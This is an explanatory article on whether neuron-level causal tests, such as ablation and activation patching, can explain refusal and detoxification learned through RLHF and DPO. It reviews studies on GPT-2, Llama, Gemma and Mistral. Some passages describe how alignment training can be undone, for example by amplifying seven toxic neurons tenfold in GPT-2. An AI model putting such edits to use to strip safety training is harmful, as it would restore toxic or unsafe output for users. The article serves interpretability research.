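# Can neuron-level causal analysis explain behaviour shaped by RLHF?

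## Preference training, neurons and causal tests

In neuron-level causal analysis, researchers change the activity of individual units inside a neural network and measure how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Since about 2024, several groups have applied it to behaviour that language models acquire late in training, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic language and correcting a user who has said something false. Developers instil much of this behaviour by training models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

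It is not yet known whether a small set of identifiable neurons produces behaviour shaped by RLHF. If so, a developer could inspect or repair that behaviour directly, and anyone with the model's weights could remove it the same way. If training instead spreads its effect thinly over most of the network, a list of neurons will explain little of the behaviour.

### From text prediction to preferences

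In pre-training, developers adjust a language model's weights so that it assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

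Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect good answers to instructions and train the model on them with the same next-token objective. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format, but the examples don't show which of two passable answers people prefer. Preference training, the general term for RLHF and related methods, provides this information.

RLHF has two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that gives each answer y a single score r(y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

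P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the second step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises

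average r(y) − β · KL(p‖q)

Here p is the model in training and q is the reference model, normally a frozen copy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far p's probabilities have moved from q's, and β sets how strongly this change is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

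The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For any reward r, the best possible p is q(y) multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round gives the reward in terms of the model: r(y) equals β log[p(y)/q(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of answers:

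loss = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺)/q(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/q(y⁻)] )

At the start of training, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. With a larger β, the same change would reduce the loss more, so the model would need to move less far from the reference to fit the data. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both answers often falls, with that of the rejected answer falling further.

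### What neuron studies mean by "RLHF"

Papers on neurons use the term "RLHF" loosely. Many of them examine DPO runs, which use no reward model. Others examine published instruct models, which companies release after instruction and preference training, and it is hard to separate the effects of each training stage in these models.

In *Perturbation Probing*, for example, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) explain refusal neurons as the product of RLHF working against a tendency from pre-training. But one of the models they study, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, learned by distillation, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained it first on answers from larger models and then to match a larger Qwen3 model's token scores on text that Qwen3-4B had itself generated. Only the family's flagship models went through a four-stage process ending in reinforcement learning, where one of several reward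 signals came from human preference data. Any human preferences that shaped Qwen3-4B's refusals therefore reached it through the larger models.

Meta's recipe mixes the stages differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of training. In each round, a reward model selected the best of several sampled answers, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and then applied DPO with β = 0.1. Human preferences therefore entered through the supervised step as well as through DPO. Newer recipes also include other stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing a published base model with its instruct version measures the combined effect of all these stages.

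Some experiments avoid the problem because the researchers did the training themselves. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, applied DPO alone to four pre-trained models, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and kept the model from each stage. Designs like these let researchers attribute a change to preference training, though the training is on a far smaller scale than a commercial developer's.

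### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer maintains a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector h becomes

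h + attention(h) + MLP( h + attention(h) )

The vector that emerges at the top is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers added on the way.

An MLP layer is itself a sum. If x is its input and the layer has n hidden units, then

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Each hidden unit is one MLP neuron, which is what "neuron" means in most of the literature on the subject. The vector kᵢ determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and f is a simple non-linear function. The neuron's activation, mᵢ, is a number that changes from token to token, while its value vector, vᵢ, stays fixed once training ends. The neuron's only effect is to add its value vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

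Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models use a gated variant, in which two input vectors set the activation:

mᵢ = f(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

The sum over value vectors is unchanged, but the second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can subtract its value vector as strongly as it can add it. Based on the percentages Chen and colleagues report, Llama 2 7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues found that DPO left the value vectors in their models almost unchanged, probably because of the pull towards the reference model. This stability makes it reasonable to compare the same neuron before and after training.

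To test whether a neuron affects a behaviour, researchers need to measure the behaviour as a number. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Refusals tend to open with "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Liu and colleagues calculate a logit gap, which is the average logit of the refusal openings minus that of the compliant ones. A positive gap predicts a refusal, and in three model families its sign matched the generated answer on 94–100% of harmful prompts. Because logits are linear in the final vector, the gap grows along a single direction in the residual stream. A neuron's direct effect on the gap is its activation times the extent to which its value vector points in that direction. The neuron may also affect the gap indirectly, because later layers process what it added.

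### Ablation, amplification, patching and restoration

Four interventions recur in this research.

- Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it.
- Amplification multiplies the contribution by a factor above one, often two. It shows whether more of the component brings more of the behaviour, and tests neither necessity nor sufficiency.
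- Activation patching replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not is a test of sufficiency. Copying in the opposite direction is a test of necessity.
- Restoration begins with a prompt that researchers have altered so that the behaviour weakens, for instance by scrambling the letters of a dangerous word. They then return the chosen neurons to their original values. The share of the behaviour that comes back measures how much of the damage passed through those neurons, which makes this a sufficiency test for one kind of damage.

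Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two small circuits. In the first, the output requires both of two components, so breaking either one breaks the output, but repairing only one when both are broken does not restore it. In the second, either component is enough, so repairing one restores the output and breaking only one has no effect.

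*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when nothing else is active. Patching experiments test a weaker form of sufficiency. The rest of the network keeps running, so a positive result means that the component was enough given that other activity.

The result of a causal test also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and regard the average over a dataset as a slightly more principled choice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. Giving the selected neurons their values from other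 capital questions also did almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model therefore relied on these neurons even though they carried nothing specific to the question.

Patching activations between two prompts suits questions such as which landmark a sentence mentions. It suits preference training less well, because the difference of interest is between two models. Yang and colleagues therefore set neurons in the pre-trained model to their average activations after DPO. Chen and colleagues patch one token at a time. They run the DPO model on the text so far, copy the chosen neurons' activations into the earlier model, let that model produce the next token, and repeat until the answer is complete.

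### Three neurons with numbers

In a simple example, a model has three neurons, A, B and C, and a refusal logit gap of −5 before any of them contributes. Each unit of activation in A or C raises the gap by 1. B's value vector points in an unrelated direction, so B doesn't change the gap. The activations of A, B and C are 4, 5 and 3 on a harmful prompt, and 0, 0 and 3 on a harmless one. The gap is then −5 + 4 + 0 + 3 = +2 for the harmful prompt, which the model refuses, and −5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = −2 for the harmless one, which it answers.

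| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, harmful / harmless prompt | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Harmful prompt: gap after ablation | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Harmful prompt: gap with the neuron's harmless value | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Harmless prompt: gap with the neuron's harmful value | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt: gap after doubling the neuron | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Neuron B correlates perfectly with refusal, and its activation differs more between the two prompts than A's does, so a researcher who ranked neurons by that difference would put B first. Yet ablating B leaves the gap at +2, and no other intervention on B changes anything either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) makes the same point about probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. A probe's high accuracy does not mean that the model uses the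 information. In a real network, a null result under ablation is weaker evidence than it is here, because a backup route may take over when a neuron that the model uses is ablated.

Removing neuron A turns the refusal into compliance, and copying its value from the harmful prompt into the harmless run produces a refusal, so A is necessary and, in this setting, sufficient for refusal. Neuron C resembles Yavuz's twelve neurons. Ablating it also ends the refusal, but its activation is the same on both prompts, so it contains no information about harm. Doubling C's activation makes the model refuse the harmless request.

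### Involvement, control and mechanism

Experiments of this kind can support claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that certain neurons are involved in a behaviour. This claim holds if intervening on them changes the output by clearly more than the same intervention on equally many random neurons from the same layers. A and C meet this standard, but B does not. Correlation alone is not enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that if activations in a layer predict refusal, one may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

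Saying that neurons control a behaviour is a stronger claim. Removing their contribution should stop the behaviour, and supplying it should produce the behaviour, on prompts that weren't used to select the neurons. The effect should appear in complete answers as well as in the logits of the first token, and it should be selective. Doubling C produces refusals for every request, so it fails to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the purpose of refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept that a clean result shows that an intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. They don't accept that it identifies *the* refusal mechanism or supports predictions about new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals).

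The strongest claim is that we know how the neurons compute the behaviour. It requires an account of what in the prompt activates them, what they add to the residual stream and what later layers do with it. The account must also predict the results of new interventions. Researchers call the formal version of this requirement causal abstraction. Under it, a high-level description is correct if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a strong case as one in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Neuron A passes the tests for control, but the table doesn't explain why its activation is 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other. The computation that distinguishes a harmful request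 from a harmless one happens somewhere before A, and intervening on A doesn't explain it.

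## Toxic language after DPO: from a few neurons to half the network

Toxic language became an early test case for neuron-level explanations of preference training. Base models produce it readily when a prompt invites it, and automatic classifiers can score it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, before and after DPO. It concluded that DPO left the neurons that promote toxic words in place and lowered their activation. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later tested this explanation on four models and found that it accounted for 2% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Their alternative explanation involves more than half of the MLP neurons in each model.

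### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier, or probe, on a public set of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its input for each comment was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The classifier's weights form a vector w, which they took as the direction of toxicity in the residual stream. They then measured the cosine similarity between w and the value vector of each of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They kept the 128 neurons with the highest values.

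Multiplying a value vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words. Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional" and "hypocritical", and neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward".

To check that such vectors affect the output, the researchers used 1,199 prompts from the "challenge" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web. Prompts in this subset elicit extremely toxic continuations. Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting a multiple of w lowered it to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. The test shows that these directions affect toxicity. It doesn't measure how much neuron 770 contributes when the model runs normally, because the researchers chose each multiple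 so that the loss of fluency roughly matched DPO's.

For DPO, the researchers built pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation unaided. For the rejected one, the researchers used the probe to push the model towards toxic text. The preference labels therefore came from how the pairs were built, not from people comparing the texts. Because the probe was used to produce the rejected texts, they were toxic in the sense that w measures, which makes DPO's effect more likely to show up along w.

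After DPO, every weight vector in the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, but the activations of the toxic vectors had fallen. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift in the residual stream. They argue that small weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent displacement, which they call an offset, and that this moved the stream out of the region where the toxic neurons activate.

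Much of the offset came from neurons that were nearly inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by −0.02 along some direction, the neuron's output along that direction changes by (−0.1) × (−0.02) = +0.002. One such change is negligible, but thousands of them can displace the residual stream. This explains why most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. In Llama 2 7B, whose neurons are gated, Lee and colleagues found equally small weight changes and concluded that the gates had switched the toxic neurons off.

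They then reversed the effect of DPO on GPT-2 by multiplying the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and fluency did not suffer. The model had clearly kept its capacity for toxic text. The result is weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed that capacity, because amplifying a neuron that promotes swear words will produce more of them whether or not DPO worked by reducing that neuron's activation.

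### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues measured the toxic neurons' share of the effect directly. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO, using pairs made by Lee and colleagues' method, and fitted a new probe to each model, with 91–96% accuracy. They used the Detoxify classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each continuation of the same 1,199 prompts was to be toxic. To track language quality, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text, and the F1 score, which measures how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones.

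In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe. They then fixed these neurons in the pre-trained model at their average activations after DPO, taken over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, this should have lowered toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

In GPT-2, toxicity was 0.545 before DPO and 0.210 after it. With the 256 neurons patched, it was 0.465. Their share of DPO's effect is therefore

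(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 24%

The same calculation gives 3% for Llama-3.1-8B (0.008 / 0.255), 2% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. A narrower definition, which counts only neurons with a toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most, leaves 59 neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching these neurons reproduces 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and 2% or less in the others.

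These 256 neurons still have a disproportionately large effect. They make up 0.26% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, so their 24% share is about 90 times what an average set of that size would contribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is about 56. Yang and colleagues do not report patching 256 random neurons, which would have been a more direct comparison.

The estimate also depends on the method. Two earlier workshop papers from the same group (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) added up changes along the probe direction instead of patching. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed 31.8% of the toxicity reduction to toxic neurons becoming less active, while *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* put the figure at 4.9%. In all these estimates, other neurons account for most of the reduction.

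### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron's output had moved along the toxicity direction:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − m′ᵢv′ᵢ) · w/|w|

Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's average activation and value vector before DPO, and m′ᵢ and v′ᵢ are the same quantities afterwards. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron now pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity, or further away from it. Because the value vectors barely moved (cosine similarity 0.99), nearly all of the change comes from the activations:

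Δᵢ ≈ (mᵢ − m′ᵢ) × (vᵢ · w/|w|)

Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, had a positive Δᵢ, meaning that they moved away from toxicity after DPO. The others moved towards it. DPO's net effect along the probe is therefore the total shift away from toxicity minus the total shift towards it, and both totals are large.

The researchers divided the neurons with a positive Δᵢ into four groups by whether the value vector points with or against the probe and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The made-up numbers below show how a neuron in each group can lower the total by one unit.

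| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Value vector along w | Activation, before → after | Output along w, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned | Positive | +1 | 2 → 1 | +2 → +1 |
| Toxic-aligned | Negative | +1 | −1 → −2 | −1 → −2 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned | Positive | −1 | 1 → 2 | −1 → −2 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned | Negative | −1 | −2 → −1 | +2 → +1 |

Lee and colleagues considered only neurons of the kind in the first row. In GPT-2, 7% of the neurons with a positive Δᵢ are of this kind, and 90% have negative activations. In the three larger models, each group contains between 20% and 30% of the neurons with a positive Δᵢ.

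Yang and colleagues then patched all four groups into the pre-trained models, again using average activations after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores and the share of DPO's reduction that each set of neurons reproduces.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
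| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Neurons in the four groups | 57,501 | 239,460 | 123,898 | 238,236 |
| Share of all MLP neurons | 58% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the four groups' share in that model to 129%. Shares above 100% are possible because the patch leaves out every neuron that DPO moved towards toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 and to between 0.536 and 0.686 in the others.

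This second result also partly addresses a weakness of the method. Patching with an average fixes each neuron at one value for every prompt and token, so it removes the neuron's normal variation as well as adding DPO's shift. Chen and colleagues' token-by-token patching avoids this problem. But if the loss of variation alone made text less toxic, patching the other half of the network with averages should also have lowered toxicity, and it raised toxicity instead.

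In Llama-3.1-8B, the four groups contain 239,460 of the 458,752 MLP neurons. The explanation is neuron-level because it assigns a contribution to each neuron, but it does not locate DPO's effect in any particular part of the network, so a developer could not inspect or repair the behaviour by examining a short list of neurons. However, Lee and colleagues needed only seven neurons to undo the training in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model might reactivate toxic behaviour, though they did not test this.

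### What the grouping can show

Some of what Yang and colleagues report about the four groups follows from how they defined them. They selected neurons with a positive Δᵢ. When value vectors barely change, Δᵢ can be positive only if activation falls in a toxic-aligned neuron or rises in an anti-toxic-aligned one, which is the pattern they report. The four groups also cover every possible combination of signs, so any training run that changed activations, even one unrelated to toxicity, would produce the same four groups.

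The patching results are more informative, because a lower projection doesn't by definition produce less toxic text. But selecting the neurons makes this result easier to obtain. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the changes as "largely random". A correlation that small can still produce a net effect when summed over hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, keeping only the changes that point away from toxicity, from a large set of nearly random ones, should make the text less toxic whatever caused the changes. A useful control would apply random shifts of the same size as DPO's, select neurons by the same rule and patch them. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect specific to DPO from the effect of selection.

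The projection is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four groups contribute about equally to the reduction along the probe, but they reproduced unequal shares of DPO's effect when the researchers patched them cumulatively. The first group, toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, reproduced 3%. The next two added 9% and 29%, and the last, anti-toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, added 44%. Since the paper reports only one order, it is unclear whether the last group is more important or whether its effect depends on the other three. In Mistral, patching the first group, about 71,000 neurons that all lower the projection, reduced toxicity only to 0.502, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons reduced it to 0.455.

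One likely reason is that the projection captures only direct effects. The probe comes from the last layer, but a neuron in an early layer also affects what later layers compute. The contributions to toxicity reduction generally grow towards the end of the network, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using a last-layer probe may partly explain this.

A single probe also assumes that toxicity varies along one direction. For a richer description of GPT-2, the researchers extracted three perpendicular directions from the 128 most toxic value vectors. The tokens nearest to them were strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 74.7% of the value vectors pointed towards at least one direction and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons reduced toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another. The researchers could no longer form coherent groups of neurons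 and kept the single probe.

Both percentages are close to what chance would produce. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time and include both heads and tails the other 75%. For most neurons, then, alignment with one kind of toxic language seems to be a poor predictor of alignment with another. Whether a neuron counts as "toxic-aligned" depends on the direction the researcher chose.

DPO may also change how a model represents toxicity, in which case a fixed probe would miss part of the effect. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied DPO to a Gemma-3-1B model without earlier alignment training, and the share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11%. They measured probe accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. Probes trained before DPO scored 0.866 on the resulting model, while new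 probes trained on that model scored 0.770. After supervised fine-tuning, both kinds scored about 0.96. These results suggest that DPO can weaken the signal a linear probe detects, though they come from a single training run and Wehner and Fritz call them noisy.

### Editing activations without DPO

If Yang and colleagues' explanation is right, it should be possible to imitate DPO without using any information from a DPO model. They tested this by editing activations in the pre-trained models. The edit lowers the activations of toxic-aligned neurons slightly and raises those of anti-toxic-aligned ones:

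new mᵢ = mᵢ − α|mᵢ| if vᵢ points with w

new mᵢ = mᵢ + α|mᵢ| if vᵢ points against w

The researchers set α to 0.01, which changes each edited activation by 1%, and edited the 55% of neurons in each group with the highest cosine similarity to the probe.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity after editing | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
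| F1 after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1 after editing | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

Editing reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more in the other three models. It also left perplexity lower than DPO did, but F1 scores were 6% to 11% lower than after DPO. In Llama, editing 80% of the neurons cut toxicity to 0.045 and lowered F1 from 0.225 in the untouched model to 0.186.

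The method doesn't need a trained probe. The researchers also derived a toxicity direction from ten tokens by subtracting the average embedding of five harmless words, such as "hello" and "peace", from that of five swear words. When they edited 60% of the neurons along this direction, toxicity fell below DPO's level in Gemma and Mistral and came close to it in GPT-2 (0.238) and Llama (0.258).

The experiment confirms the prediction that many small changes to MLP activations, chosen with reference to a toxicity direction, are enough to make a model much less toxic. It is weaker evidence that DPO works the same way, because the edit moves every selected neuron away from toxicity along w, whereas DPO moves nearly half of all neurons towards it. Under DPO, alignment with the probe also barely predicts how a neuron's activation will change. The edit is closer to ordinary steering, in which researchers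 subtract a toxicity vector from the residual stream, except that the edit spreads the subtraction over many neurons and layers. A more demanding test would be predicting which neurons a new DPO run will change, and in which direction.

### A few directions, or other components

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached a similar conclusion about individual neurons. Setting the activations of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero lowered toxicity by 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and by 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The GPT-2 figure equals the drop that Yang and colleagues obtained by patching 256 neurons. Duan and colleagues also found that value vectors pointing away from the probe promote swear words when their activations are negative. A list of toxic neurons based on value vectors alone will therefore miss many that contribute to toxic text.

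Their alternative is a small set of directions that all layers share. They compared MLP outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, found the main directions in which the outputs differed in each layer, and kept those that promoted the most words from a list of swear words. They then condensed these into one subspace and removed it from the output weights of the MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered toxicity from 0.427 to 0.245, while DPO lowered it to 0.275. Removing a random subspace of the same size only lowered it to 0.413. A few directions may therefore describe toxicity fairly compactly, even though many neurons write along them. However, this finding is about what makes a base model toxic, and it doesn't show which of those directions DPO changes.

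Work on unlearning, which aims to remove a capability from a trained model, also suggests that the effect is widespread. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that an existing unlearning approach worked poorly on toxicity and replaced it with an objective that acts on several layers at once.

Yang and colleagues patched only MLP neurons, but intervening on attention heads can also reduce toxicity. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in which intervening on a small subset of heads made Mistral's text noticeably less toxic. *CausalDetox* (2026) ranks heads by an estimate of how far they are both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, then steers or fine-tunes the highest-ranking ones. That estimate comes from observed activations and toxicity labels, so it depends on statistical assumptions that a patching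 experiment would not need. Neither result shows that DPO itself acts through attention heads. To test this, researchers could copy the heads' outputs from a DPO model into its pre-trained version, as Yang and colleagues did with neurons. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model to start with, because patching more than half of its MLP neurons still left 15% of DPO's effect unexplained.

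## Safety and helpfulness: neurons found by comparing models

Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron had moved along a toxicity direction. Chen and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much their activations changed between the models before and after DPO. They then copied the DPO model's activations for the highest-ranked neurons into the earlier model. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, reproduced most of the gain in safety. The researchers call these safety neurons. They found that most of them also matter for helpfulness, and they say this overlap explains why training a model to be safer tends to make it less helpful. They first posted the work in 2024, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.

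### The change score

The 2024 version covers Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on ShareGPT, a set of about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They then applied DPO with about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF-Harmless dataset. To build that dataset, people tried to draw harmful answers out of a model and marked which of two answers was more harmful. The preferences were human judgements, unlike the automatically constructed pairs in the toxicity experiments.

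To find the neurons that DPO had changed, the researchers let the fine-tuned model answer 200 prompts and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at each generated token, about 40,000 values per neuron. They then ran the DPO model on exactly the same text. With identical text, any difference in activation must come from the training and not from the words. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of these differences:

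change score of neuron i = √( average over generated tokens of (mᵢ − m′ᵢ)² )

Here mᵢ is the activation before DPO and m′ᵢ the activation after it. Squaring keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. If DPO raises a neuron's activation by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average shift is zero but the change score is 0.1. Yang and colleagues' method, which compares averages, would miss this neuron. But the change score doesn't measure what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so a high score doesn't by itself connect a neuron with safety.

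Most neurons changed very little. In Llama 2, only 876 of roughly 350,000 scored above 0.1. The cut-off for the top 20,000 was about 0.035 in all three models. In Llama 2 and Mistral, these top 20,000 neurons were spread over many layers but were most common in the later ones. In Gemma, they clustered in the first and last layers.

### Patching at every token

Chen and colleagues then tested the top 20,000 neurons with their token-by-token patching, copying activations from the DPO model into the fine-tuned one. They scored the answers with a cost model, a reward model trained to rate how unsafe a text is. Lower scores are safer, and the researchers treated scores above zero as harmful. A list of pranks to play on a senile person, for example, scored 23.4. On Llama 2's answers, the scores correlated at −0.77 with GPT-4's ratings of harmlessness. The table shows average scores on 200 prompts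 each from the BeaverTails and HarmBench benchmarks, and the share of DPO's improvement that patching reproduced.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of MLP neurons patched | 5.7% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| BeaverTails: before DPO | −2.4 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| BeaverTails: patched | −12.0 | −13.3 | −12.6 |
| BeaverTails: after DPO | −11.8 | −13.5 | −13.6 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 102% | 97% | 81% |
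| HarmBench: before DPO | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| HarmBench: patched | −8.0 | −4.3 | −8.1 |
| HarmBench: after DPO | −11.0 | −6.1 | −11.9 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 81% | 82% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the result as restoring over 90% of safety performance. For Gemma on BeaverTails, patching restored 93% of the score (12.6 / 13.6) but only 81% of the improvement due to DPO (4.4 / 5.4). Across all three models and four benchmarks, it reproduced 67% to 104% of the improvement, with an average of 84%, and exceeded 90% in only three of the twelve cases. This is still a large effect for so few neurons, and it carried over to benchmarks that were not used to select them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by no more than 0.1.

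Patching also worked on the base models, which had not been trained to answer questions. It closed 63% to 67% of the gap between the base and DPO models on BeaverTails, although part of that gap came from supervised fine-tuning.

As a control, the researchers patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, and the cost score did not fall. They also patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect shrank quickly. The result therefore depends on which neurons are patched. But these controls are less demanding than they seem, because patching can transfer only what differs between the two models. Most random neurons have nearly the same activation before and after DPO, so copying their values barely alters the network. The controls show that DPO produces its effect through the neurons it changed most. To show that these neurons have a special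 role in safety, researchers would need to shift random neurons by equally large amounts and find that safety did not improve.

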